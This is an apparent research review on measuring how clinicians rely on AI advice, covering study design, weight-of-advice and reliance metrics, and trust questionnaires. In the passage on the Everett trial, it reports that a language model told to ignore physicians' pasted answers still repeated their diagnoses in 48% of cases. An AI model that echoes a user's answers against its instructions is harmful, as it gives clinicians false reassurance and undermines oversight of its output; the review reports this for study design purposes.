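The usual remedy is a washout, a break long enough for clinicians to forget the cases. Haygood and colleagues judged that memory could be a problem in 68 experiments, and the median gap among those that reported one was 14 days. They suggest that seven weeks should be enough, citing an experiment in which radiologists had no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found washouts ranging from a few hours to two months and cited a recommendation of at least two weeks. It also warned that people remember difficult cases longest and that clinicians' diagnostic criteria may shift during a long break. A washout reduces the effects of memory and fatigue, but most of the effects of practice and familiarity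 remain.

Using new cases at each stage avoids the memory problem. The sets of cases should match in difficulty, disease mix, and the number and type of AI errors. Since no match is perfect, researchers should also rotate the sets so each appears equally often at each stage. Using new cases requires more cases overall, and the results are less precise because the stages are compared on different cases.

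For practice and familiarity, the most direct remedy is a control arm that repeats the prediction stage. All clinicians complete the first two stages. Half then see the explanations, while the other half see predictions alone again. Suppose accuracy rises from 78% to 82% in the explanation arm and from 78% to 81% in the control arm. Repetition accounts for three of the four points, which leaves one for the explanation:

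Effect of explanation = (82 − 78) − (81 − 78) = 1 percentage point

The control arm makes the study less precise. Splitting the same number of clinicians into two equal arms doubles the standard error of the estimate, so researchers need four times as many clinicians to regain the original precision. Without the control arm, the margin of error is narrower, but the estimate combines the effect of the explanation with the effects of everything else that changed.

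### How a first answer changes behaviour

Recording a doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's prediction lets researchers see whether the doctor then moved towards the AI. If the doctor gives a diagnosis only after seeing the AI's, and both are pneumonia, researchers cannot tell whether the AI changed the doctor's diagnosis or confirmed it. Without first answers, they can still estimate average reliance by comparing how often clinicians give the AI's answer with and without seeing it, but they cannot tell which individual decisions the AI changed.

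Asking people for a first answer may itself change what they do. They may anchor on that answer, sticking with it because they have committed to it, or they may think harder about the case and be better prepared to judge the AI's advice. Either effect can make them agree with the AI less often, but anchoring should do so whether the AI is right or wrong, while careful thought should do so mainly when the AI is wrong.

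Confidence in the first answer also matters. In the three-stage puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest.

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion can also affect how closely people read its explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 lay people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. They spent about 46% less time on the second answer when the AI agreed with them. To test attention, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation. The AI agreed with everyone who took this test, and 87% of them missed the instruction. If clinicians behave the same way, they will have little chance of learning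 from an explanation that they and the AI have made the same mistake.

### Experiments on who goes first

In an early experiment, answering first made specialists less receptive to the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight gave their own answers first and could then revise them.

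Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output immediately and on 89% when they answered first. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. Where the AI had flagged a finding, radiologists marked it as present 71% of the time if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they answered first.

The clearest evidence comes from findings near the AI's threshold. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below the threshold should have been fairly similar apart from the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 48% of those just above it as present and 20% of those just below. For radiologists who answered first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The flags probably explain little of this second gap, because this group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers.

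Answering first did not make the radiologists much better at telling good advice from bad. On findings that specialists usually agree about, those who answered first were slightly less accurate than the other group when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%), though the second difference is well within the margin of error. This pattern looks more like anchoring than better judgement. They also called the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, although with so few participants this could be chance.

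*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) varied when 70 American physicians saw a language model's analysis. The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, listing possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. In one arm, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 answered first using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The AI also produced a summary comparing its reasoning with theirs.

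Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The plausible range for the difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (p = 0.026).

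Both arms did better than the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources. That baseline came from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so their improvement of about 7 points includes any benefit from reconsidering the case. The trial had no group that revised its answers without AI.

The trial also found that the physicians' answers could influence the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was instructed to disregard them when producing its own independent list. In a sample of 58 cases, that list still included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake gives false reassurance, so researchers should generate its output before the clinician answers.

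Two other experiments suggest that answering first can help in at least some cases. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians were most accurate when they made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, less accurate when the advice came with the clinical information, and least accurate with no advice. Those who answered first were also better at telling correct from incorrect advice, as one would expect if they had thought harder. Physicians in this experiment had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than usual.

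*The Devil's Advocate* describes a crossover study in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion helped on cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on difficult ones. The proposed reason is that experts who have committed to an answer see a conflicting suggestion as a challenge to their authority and resist it even when they need help. A dermatology study discussed later in this report also compares AI-first with human-first decisions.

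These results do not support a general rule about who should go first. Researchers testing a particular product should use the order the hospital intends to use. If the product would show its advice immediately but they need first answers to measure reliance, they can skip the first answer on some randomly chosen cases to check whether asking for it changes the final answer.

### A protocol for a three-stage study

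The following protocol combines revision within a case, new cases in each session and a control arm. It takes two sessions.

1. Generate and save all the predictions and explanations in advance, so that every clinician sees the same ones and nobody's answers can influence them.
2. Prepare two matched sets of cases with similar AI errors. Give half of the clinicians set A first and the other half set B first, and shuffle the cases for each person.
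3. Train everyone on separate practice cases until their reading times level off.
4. In the first session, have clinicians judge each case alone (stage 1), then show them the prediction and let them revise their answer (stage 2).
5. Assign clinicians at random to an explanation arm or a control arm, balancing the two on specialty and on unaided accuracy in the first session.
6. Hold the second session after the same interval for both arms. Just before it, teach the explanation arm how to read the explanations, and give the control arm an equally long refresher on the predictions.
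7. In the second session, use the other set of cases. Clinicians again judge each case alone first. The explanation arm then sees the prediction with its explanation (stage 3), while the control arm sees only the prediction. Both arms can revise their answers.
8. In both sessions, skip the first answer on a random fifth of the cases to test whether giving one changes the final answer.

| When | What to record |
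|---|---|
| Before the first session | Specialty, experience with the task, previous use of AI and initial trust in it |
| Each case, before any AI output | Answer, confidence, main reasons and time taken |
| Each case, after the prediction alone | Revised answer, confidence and time taken |
| Each case, after the prediction and explanation | Revised answer, confidence, time taken and how long the explanation was on screen |
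| After each session | Trust in the AI and tiredness |
| At the end | How helpful the explanations were, and what the clinician thought the study was testing |

Both arms should answer the same questions about each case, since writing down reasons takes time and may itself make people think more carefully.

For the main analysis, researchers calculate how much the final answers improved from the first session to the second in each arm, then subtract the control arm's improvement from the explanation arm's. They should do this separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and can use the same subtraction for reliance, confidence and trust. If the unaided answers improve between sessions in the control arm, clinicians have learned something from practice or from the predictions. If the unaided answers improve more in the explanation arm, the explanations may have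 taught clinicians something they can use without the AI.

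## Measuring reliance and whether it was justified

Once a study has recorded clinicians' answers at each stage, researchers can calculate how far the AI changed those answers and whether following it was the better choice. The calculations for numerical estimates, such as the age of a pregnancy in days, differ from those for choices between fixed answers, such as benign or malignant.

### Agreement

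Agreement is the share of cases in which the clinician's answer matches the AI's. It is easy to calculate and doesn't require the clinician to answer before seeing the AI's answer, but it does not measure influence, because the clinician might have given the same answer without the AI. Suppose a clinician and an AI each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% before the clinician has seen any AI output. An AI trained on clinicians' labels probably shares some of their mistakes, which raises agreement further.

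For numerical estimates, researchers also have to decide how close counts as a match. Nicolson and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate the age of pregnancies from ultrasound images. Their model predicted a range about two weeks wide, and any estimate inside the range counted as agreement. The clinicians agreed with the model 70% of the time when they could see its predictions, but they had agreed 35% of the time before seeing any.

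Agreement with the AI can be an even more misleading measure of reliance in yes-or-no tasks. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 skin lesions each, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong for five of them. The dermatologists' answers matched the AI's in 63.5% of decisions before they saw the advice and 67.5% afterwards, so the second figure alone would overstate how much they relied on the advice.

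Comparing agreement before and after the advice solves this problem, but it does not show whether the changes were for the better. Neither does the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Someone who switches often may be correcting mistakes or making new ones. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), eight reported agreement and eight reported the switch fraction.

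### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the weight of advice (WoA) measures how much of the distance to the AI's estimate a person covers:

WoA = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − AI estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 190 days, sees the AI's estimate of 205 and changes to 200, they have closed 10 days of the 15-day gap, so the WoA is 0.67. A value of 0 means they kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. A negative value means they moved away from the AI's estimate, and a value above 1 means they went past it.

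*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains the advantage of weight of advice (WoA) over looking only at the final answer. A person's final estimate may be close to the model's because they moved a long way toward it, in which case WoA is high, or because they started near it, in which case WoA is low.

The WoA comes from experiments on how people use advice from others. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, these experiments typically find a mean of 0.3, so people give their own judgement more weight than the advice. A doctor who fully adopts the advice in three cases out of ten and ignores it in the other seven has the same mean as one who always moves 30% of the way towards it, so researchers should report the distribution of values as well as the mean.

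When the clinician's first estimate already equals the AI's, the formula divides by zero. Researchers drop the case because it can't show how far the AI moved the clinician's estimate. Exact matches can be rare. They made up 0.67% of the observations in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, an experiment on advice-taking.

Near matches are a bigger problem, because a small gap between the first estimate and the AI's can produce a very large WoA even when the clinician's revision is ordinary. If the first estimate is 204 days, the AI's is 205 and the second is 210, the WoA is 6. Nicolson and colleagues excluded every case in which the first estimate was within a week of the model's, because the model predicted two-week ranges and they considered such estimates to be in agreement already. Their average therefore describes influence only in cases where the clinician and the model disagreed.

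Many researchers also cut off extreme values. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 2.67% of values fell outside the range from 0 to 1 and were moved to the nearer limit. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites a figure of about 6% for people who go past the advice. Küper and colleagues used limits of −1 and 1, which keep some information about people who move away from the AI's advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that cutting off values can mask how strongly people respond. They used a variant that divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the AI's estimate. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. If the first estimate is 190 and the AI's estimate is 205, second estimates of 195 and 175 both score 0.33, although 195 is a move towards the AI's estimate and 175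 is a move away from it.

A better solution is to fit one weight to all the cases together, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does. The method finds the single weight that best predicts how far people moved, and gives each case an importance proportional to the square of the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Suppose a clinician covers all of a 2-day gap and 4 days of a 20-day gap. The separate WoA values are 1 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.6. The pooled weight is much lower:

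(2 × 2 + 4 × 20) / (2² + 20²) = 84 / 404 = 0.21

Near matches hardly affect this figure, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off for dropping them. But a few very large disagreements can dominate it.

All these versions need a first estimate that the AI has not already influenced. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* describes a pilot in which lay people priced a New York apartment, saw a model's prediction, revised their price and moved on to the next apartment. Some of them could see a simple model with only two features. Their first estimates were closer than other people's to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the model's rule from earlier apartments. The gap between their first estimates and the predictions was therefore smaller, so their WoA was not comparable with that of other groups. In the main experiment, participants priced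 all 12 apartments before they heard about the model, then went through them again with a reminder of their own first price for each.

### Whether following the AI was warranted

A high WoA shows that the AI influenced the clinician, which is good only if the AI's estimate was worth following. For numerical estimates, it is unclear when an AI counts as right. A prediction six days from the truth might be excellent late in pregnancy and poor early on. Nicolson and colleagues avoid setting a limit by comparing the AI with the clinician:

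- The clinician relied on the AI if their second estimate was closer to the AI's than their first was.
- Reliance was warranted if the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate.

Reliance is appropriate if the clinician relied on the AI when it was warranted or did not rely on it when it was unwarranted. Over-reliance is relying on the AI when it is unwarranted, and under-reliance is not relying on it when it is warranted.

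In this definition, "relied" means the same as a WoA between 0 and 2. Rearranging the WoA formula gives:

second estimate − AI estimate = (1 − WoA) × (first estimate − AI estimate)

The second estimate is therefore closer than the first to the AI's whenever 1 − WoA is between −1 and 1, that is, when the WoA is between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the clinician has moved past the AI's estimate and ended up as far from it as they began.

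Three invented pregnancies show how the definition works. All figures are in days.

| Truth | First estimate | AI estimate | Second estimate | WoA | Error before and after | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 190 | 205 | 200 | 0.67 | 20, then 10 | Appropriate reliance |
| 150 | 155 | 170 | 160 | 0.33 | 5, then 10 | Over-reliance |
| 200 | 194 | 205 | 207 | 1.18 | 6, then 7 | Appropriate reliance |

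Moving towards the AI's estimate was justified in the 210-day pregnancy, where the AI was 5 days off and the clinician was 20 days off, but not in the 150-day pregnancy, where the AI was 20 days off and the clinician was 5 days off.

The 200-day pregnancy is less intuitive. The AI was slightly more accurate than the clinician's first estimate, so moving towards it counts as appropriate, even though the clinician went too far and ended up less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues state that they define appropriateness by whether the model's relative accuracy justified the behaviour, not by whether the estimate improved.

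Clinicians can also be classed as over-relying on advice that reduced their error. Suppose the truth is 200 days, the clinician first says 196, the AI says 206 and the clinician settles on 199. This counts as over-reliance because the AI was less accurate than the clinician, yet the error fell from four days to one. The clinician's first estimate was too low and the AI's was too high, so a compromise was closer to the truth than either. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway is generally sensible when advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, but this definition can count doing so as over-reliance. Researchers should therefore report the change in error as well.

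The definition also ignores how far the person moves towards the AI and how much more accurate the AI is. It treats moving one day towards the AI's estimate the same as adopting it, and an AI that is one day more accurate the same as one that is three weeks more accurate. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a similar objection to all-or-nothing measures. Wrongly following the AI is a minor mistake if the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right, but a serious one if the person was much more likely to be right.

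If a clinician's first estimate equals the AI's, the clinician cannot move closer to the AI's estimate and the AI cannot be more accurate than the clinician, so the formulas always count the case as appropriate. Leaving out these exact matches prevents them from raising the score.

Another possible objection is that the definition relies on hindsight. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, instead consider whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right on a given case. They estimated each person's chance of being right from how that person would probably decide similar cases, then compared it with the AI's. By this standard, following an AI with low confidence can still be justified if the person is even less likely to be right. In their experiment, 293 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants relied on the AI more appropriately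 when the system guided them using both chances than when it used only the AI's confidence. Judging by likelihood is fairer to the individual decision, but it requires a good model of each clinician, whereas the hindsight definition requires only the correct answer for each case.

### Chance movement between sessions

Clinicians rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. If a study collects the first and second estimates in different sessions, some of the movement towards the AI's prediction will be due to chance.

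Suppose a clinician ignores the AI and makes a fresh estimate in the second session. The fresh estimate is equally likely to be closer to the AI's than the first one was or further from it, so about half of the cases will count as reliance under the definition.

The share of "appropriate reliance" can be higher than half. After a poor first estimate, when reliance was warranted, a fresh estimate will probably be closer to the truth, and so closer to any reasonably accurate AI prediction. After a good first estimate, a fresh one will probably be further from the AI prediction, which counts under the definition as rightly ignoring the AI.

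The table shows an invented example. The clinician's error is equally likely to be anything from 20 days too low to 20 days too high, and errors in different sessions are independent. The AI's prediction is always 5 days off, and the clinician never looks at it.

| Clinician's first estimate | Share of cases | Fresh estimate closer to the AI's | Counted as appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than the AI's | 75% | 58% | 58% |
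| More accurate than the AI's | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| All cases | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

So a study could report 62.5% appropriate reliance even if no clinician had consulted the AI. The exact figure will vary because real clinicians tend to repeat some of their errors on the same image.

Chance movement also inflates the WoA. If a first estimate happened to fall unusually far from the AI's, a fresh one will tend to be closer. Without any influence from the AI, the pooled weight comes to about:

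(standard deviation of the clinician's repeat estimates)² / (typical gap between first estimate and AI)²

The standard deviation describes how much one clinician's estimates of the same case vary between sessions, and the typical gap is the root mean square of the gaps. If the standard deviation is 10 days and the typical gap is 20 days, the pooled weight is 100/400, or 0.25. This is slightly below the typical result in experiments where people did see advice.

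Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again two weeks later with an AI's predictions. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the AI's prediction had nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate. They interpret this as anchoring on the AI, but the AI's predictions and the experts' second estimates both partly track the true percentage, so one would help to predict the other even if the experts had never seen the AI's predictions. The AI's weight was also greater under time pressure. That could mean more reliance, but hurried estimates are probably also less consistent, which would increase the weight even if reliance stayed the same.

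Chance also affects their count of harmful changes. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, the expert had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold when working alone, but two weeks later gave an estimate on the wrong side, as the AI did. An expert whose first estimate was 27% could cross the threshold without any help from the AI. The experts became more accurate with the AI, which suggests that it influenced them, but the study had no repeat reading without AI to show how much of the change was due to chance or practice.

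Such a repeat stage provides the baseline by having clinicians judge the same cases twice without AI, as far apart as the unaided and aided sessions. Researchers calculate reliance for the repeat estimates as though the clinicians had seen the AI's predictions. If 52% of the repeat estimates are closer to the AI's, compared with 81% of the aided estimates, the AI accounts for about 29 of the 81 percentage points. Nicolson and colleagues used separate sessions but had no repeat stage, so their figures for WoA and appropriate reliance include an unknown amount of chance movement.

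Agreement does not have this problem, because chance moves estimates out of the AI's range about as often as into it. The rise in agreement from 35% to 70% in their study is therefore better evidence of influence than a WoA from the same data. The average distance between clinicians' estimates and the AI's is equally robust and does not require researchers to choose a range.

Researchers can also avoid most random changes in answers by letting clinicians revise each answer immediately, with their first answer still in view. Küper and colleagues did this, and few answers seemed to change at random. In 3,399 decisions, the dermatologist and the AI were initially both right or both wrong, and the dermatologist's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only nine of them. Agreement with the AI may have discouraged changes, so random changes could be somewhat more common when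 the two disagree. Even with immediate revision, a second look at the case can still affect the clinician's answer.

### Yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks

When the answers are fixed, the AI is either right or wrong, so many researchers count a decision as appropriate reliance if the person ends up with the AI's answer when it is right and a different answer when it is wrong. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of their 22 experiments took this approach. On yes-or-no questions, this measure equals final accuracy. It also counts agreement with a correct AI as appropriate reliance even if the person would have given the same answer without it.

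*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a measure of "appropriate reliance" can mislead. Adding written explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper cautions that the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

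Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by using the first answer and counting only cases in which exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at the start. If both gave the same answer and the person kept it, nobody can tell which of the two the person relied on. If the person then chose something else, they relied on neither. The remaining cases give two measures:

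- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person adopted the AI's answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Suppose a doctor judges 200 scans as normal or abnormal. Alone, the doctor is right on 140 and the AI on 160. Both are right on 120 and both are wrong on 20, so they disagree on the other 60.

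| First answers | Doctor switches to the AI's answer | Doctor keeps own answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right (40 scans) | 24 (mistake corrected) | 16 (under-reliance) | RAIR = 24/40 = 60% |
| Doctor right, AI wrong (20 scans) | 5 (over-reliance) | 15 (right answer kept) | RSR = 15/20 = 75% |

The doctor gains 24 right answers and loses 5, so accuracy rises from 70% to 79.5%.

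A doctor could maximise either measure alone without using any judgement. Accepting everything the AI suggested would give an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and ignoring the AI would give the reverse. Final accuracy is no substitute for the two measures, because a doctor who accepted everything would be right on 80% of the scans, almost the same as the doctor in the table, who resisted three-quarters of the AI's misleading answers.

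The two measures together also show whether people distinguish good advice from bad. Someone who switches in a random 30% of disagreements will have an RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. The two add up to about 100% at any rate of switching if the switching is unrelated to whether the AI is right. A sum above 100% means the person switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The doctor in the table has a sum of 135%.

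This check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 lay people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. Without explanations, participants had an RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. They switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of cases when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they were probably just reluctant to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction, RAIR rose to 38.9% (p = 0.05) and RSR hardly changed, at 69.5%. The sum of the two rose from about 101% to 108%, which is a small improvement in telling right advice from wrong. Final accuracy would not have revealed this improvement, because it did not differ significantly between the groups.

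Explanations can also move the two measures in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than lists of features did, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. A researcher who had measured only RAIR would have recommended the examples. Among clinicians, RAIR was 10% and RSR was 86% for the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, compared with a RAIR of 64% and an RSR of 65% for the 46 physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues.

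A high sum does not prove that people assessed the AI's advice. Clinicians are often less confident when they are wrong, so they may switch more readily in those cases without examining the advice. Comparing people who were equally confident in their first answers helps to rule this out.

Comparing groups is also difficult because each person's first answers determine which cases count. An expert's few mistakes are probably on the hardest scans, while a novice also gets easy ones wrong, so a difference in RAIR between them may reflect the difficulty of the scans rather than their attitude to the AI. Comparing the groups on the same scans, or adjusting for difficulty, reduces this problem.

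In multiple-choice tasks, the clinician and the AI can give different wrong answers. A clinician who switches from their own wrong diagnosis to the AI's has relied on the AI, but neither RAIR nor RSR counts the case. Researchers can report these switches separately.

The rate of overreliance also depends on the denominator. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 82 times. That is 1.5% of all 5,352 decisions, but 14.4% of the 569 in which they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues reported 7% as a share of all AI-assisted estimates, so their figure is not comparable with the 14.4%.

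### The clinical cost of an error

RAIR and RSR give every case the same weight. Suppose missing a cancer is as bad as ten needless biopsies. If each of the 24 mistakes the doctor corrected would have led to a needless biopsy, and each of the 5 right answers the doctor abandoned was a cancer, the AI prevented 24 units of harm and caused 50. If the 24 corrections were cancers and the 5 new mistakes were needless biopsies, it prevented 240 units and caused 5. RAIR, RSR and accuracy are the same in both situations.

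The measures for numerical estimates have the same limitation. In Rosbach and colleagues' task, one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist puts a sample above this level when it is really below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The opposite error is usually less harmful. Estimating 27% when the true value is 23% can therefore matter more than estimating 80% when it is 60%, although the error is much smaller.

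Guo and colleagues offer a way to include these consequences. Researchers first assign a value to each possible outcome, such as a cancer found or a needless biopsy. They then compare the participants' average result with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same cases and both recommendations, and chooses the better one as often as this information allows. Part of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest from following it in the wrong cases. A warning about the AI's error rate might reduce the first part, but reducing the second requires clinicians to get better at telling which predictions are wrong.

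This method depends on the values researchers choose, so they should agree on them with clinicians and patients before seeing the results. If they cannot agree, researchers can report RAIR and RSR separately for patients with and without the disease. Readers can then see whether the AI's harm fell mainly on people whose cancer was missed or on people who had an unnecessary test. This split leaves fewer informative decisions in each group, so the study needs to plan for more decisions from the start.

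## Measuring trust and confidence

What researchers learn by asking clinicians about trust depends on the question, because four different attitudes can pass for trust in AI.

| Attitude | Sample question or statement |
|---|---|
| Trust in this output | How much do you trust the AI suggestion? |
| Trust in the system | I believe in the system. |
| Propensity to trust technology | Technology is reliable. |
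| Confidence in one's own answer | How confident are you in your answer? |

A radiologist may trust a system that has been right all morning but doubt its result for one blurred scan. Propensity to trust technology is a stable trait that may help explain why participants differ, but seeing a heat map should not change it. Confidence is how sure clinicians are of their own answer, which is easy to confuse with trust once they have adopted the AI's answer.

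Researchers can distinguish confidence from different kinds of trust by asking about each separately. In *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, professionals who assess autism judged the risk shown in each video, then rated their confidence in that judgement and their trust in the AI's decision for that case. At the end, they answered a question about their trust in AI-provided information in general.

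A questionnaire's name does not reliably indicate which attitude it measures. *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess the Radiologists' Views* presents a questionnaire with a section called "Trust", but it measures how radiologists feel about AI in their field rather than whether they trust a particular system.

### Questionnaires after a stage

Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements, such as "I am confident in the system", express trust, and five express distrust.

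Researchers often reword the statements. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) applies them to explanations, using versions such as "This explanation is reliable" and "This explanation is misleading". This changes what the score measures, because a clinician can find a heat map misleading and still trust the prediction.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman and colleagues proposed a trust scale for explainable AI based on the one by Jian and colleagues. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) points out that using this scale alone does not measure the effect of an explanation. Researchers have to compare scores collected with and without the explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* also describes a much shorter scale, on which people report only whether they trust the machine and whether they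 are prepared to rely on it. The second item is about intention, which Lee and See distinguish from trust.

The scale by Jian and colleagues has the best evidence of validity for AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 American adults two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other, for example by giving brown as the colour of the sky. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not. The scale can therefore detect a large difference in quality, but an explanation will probably change trust much less.

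In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) also found the scale valid and reliable for several uses of AI. They considered its 12 statements too many for frequent use, so they developed a version with three. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, scores on both versions changed with the trustworthiness of the system, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

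Clinicians may respond differently from the general public. Scharowski and colleagues did not test medical AI and recommend that future studies do so. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for health advice, but it is for members of the public, who usually lack the medical training to check the advice.

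Studies are hard to compare even when each uses a reasonable measure. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found that 24 of 33 studies relied mainly on self-reports, using a mix of established scales, adapted scales and questions written for the study. The same score may therefore mean different things in different studies.

### Whether distrust is low trust

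Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two had an almost perfect negative correlation in their data (−0.95 to −0.96). Many researchers therefore reverse the ratings for the distrust statements and average the ratings for all 12 statements into one score.

Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust. A statistical model with a single dimension fitted their data poorly. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted better, although one of the usual measures of fit was still outside its recommended range. Trust was also more strongly correlated with positive feelings (0.41) than distrust was (−0.17). The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) cites a 2008 study of automation that also favoured two dimensions.

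The wording of the statements could explain this result. All the distrust statements are negative, and some people misread negative statements or pay less attention to them. Answers to the distrust statements could then form a separate group even if distrust were just low trust. Nobody has settled whether distrust in AI is a "measurement artifact or distinct construct", the question in the full title of *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023). Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could be responsible, but they think there are good theoretical reasons to separate distrust from trust.

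In practice, researchers should report two averages, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, because a single score can hide important differences. Suppose one clinician trusts a system to find fractures but distrusts it on small lung nodules, and rates all 12 statements 6. Another has barely used the system and rates them all 2. Reversing the distrust ratings turns 6 into 2 and 2 into 6, so the overall scores are:

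(7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3

(7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12 = 3.7

Both clinicians appear lukewarm, though one has strong views about the system and the other has almost none.

### Ratings after every case

Asking clinicians a single question after every case can show how their trust changes during a stage, whereas a questionnaire at the end sums up dozens of decisions in one or two numbers. Single questions are less reliable than full scales, but few clinicians would rate 12 statements after every scan.

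Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had 20 doctors diagnose 30 written cases each with a simulated AI. For each case, the doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and could then change their own. After learning the correct diagnosis, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task, based on all the cases so far. This question measures trust in the system, although the doctors answered it after every case.

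The doctors' trust was related to whether they accepted the AI's next diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Doctors rated their trust before making the decision, so they could not have adjusted the rating to match it. But the analysis pooled cases from all the doctors, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between trusting and sceptical doctors. In practice, doctors rarely learn the correct diagnosis within seconds, so their trust may change more slowly.

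Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked clinicians about their trust in each output instead. They recruited 28 clinicians involved in breast cancer care, 17 of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without AI, then ten with each of four AI systems in a fixed order. Each system showed more information than the one before, but all used the same model, which was 81% accurate.

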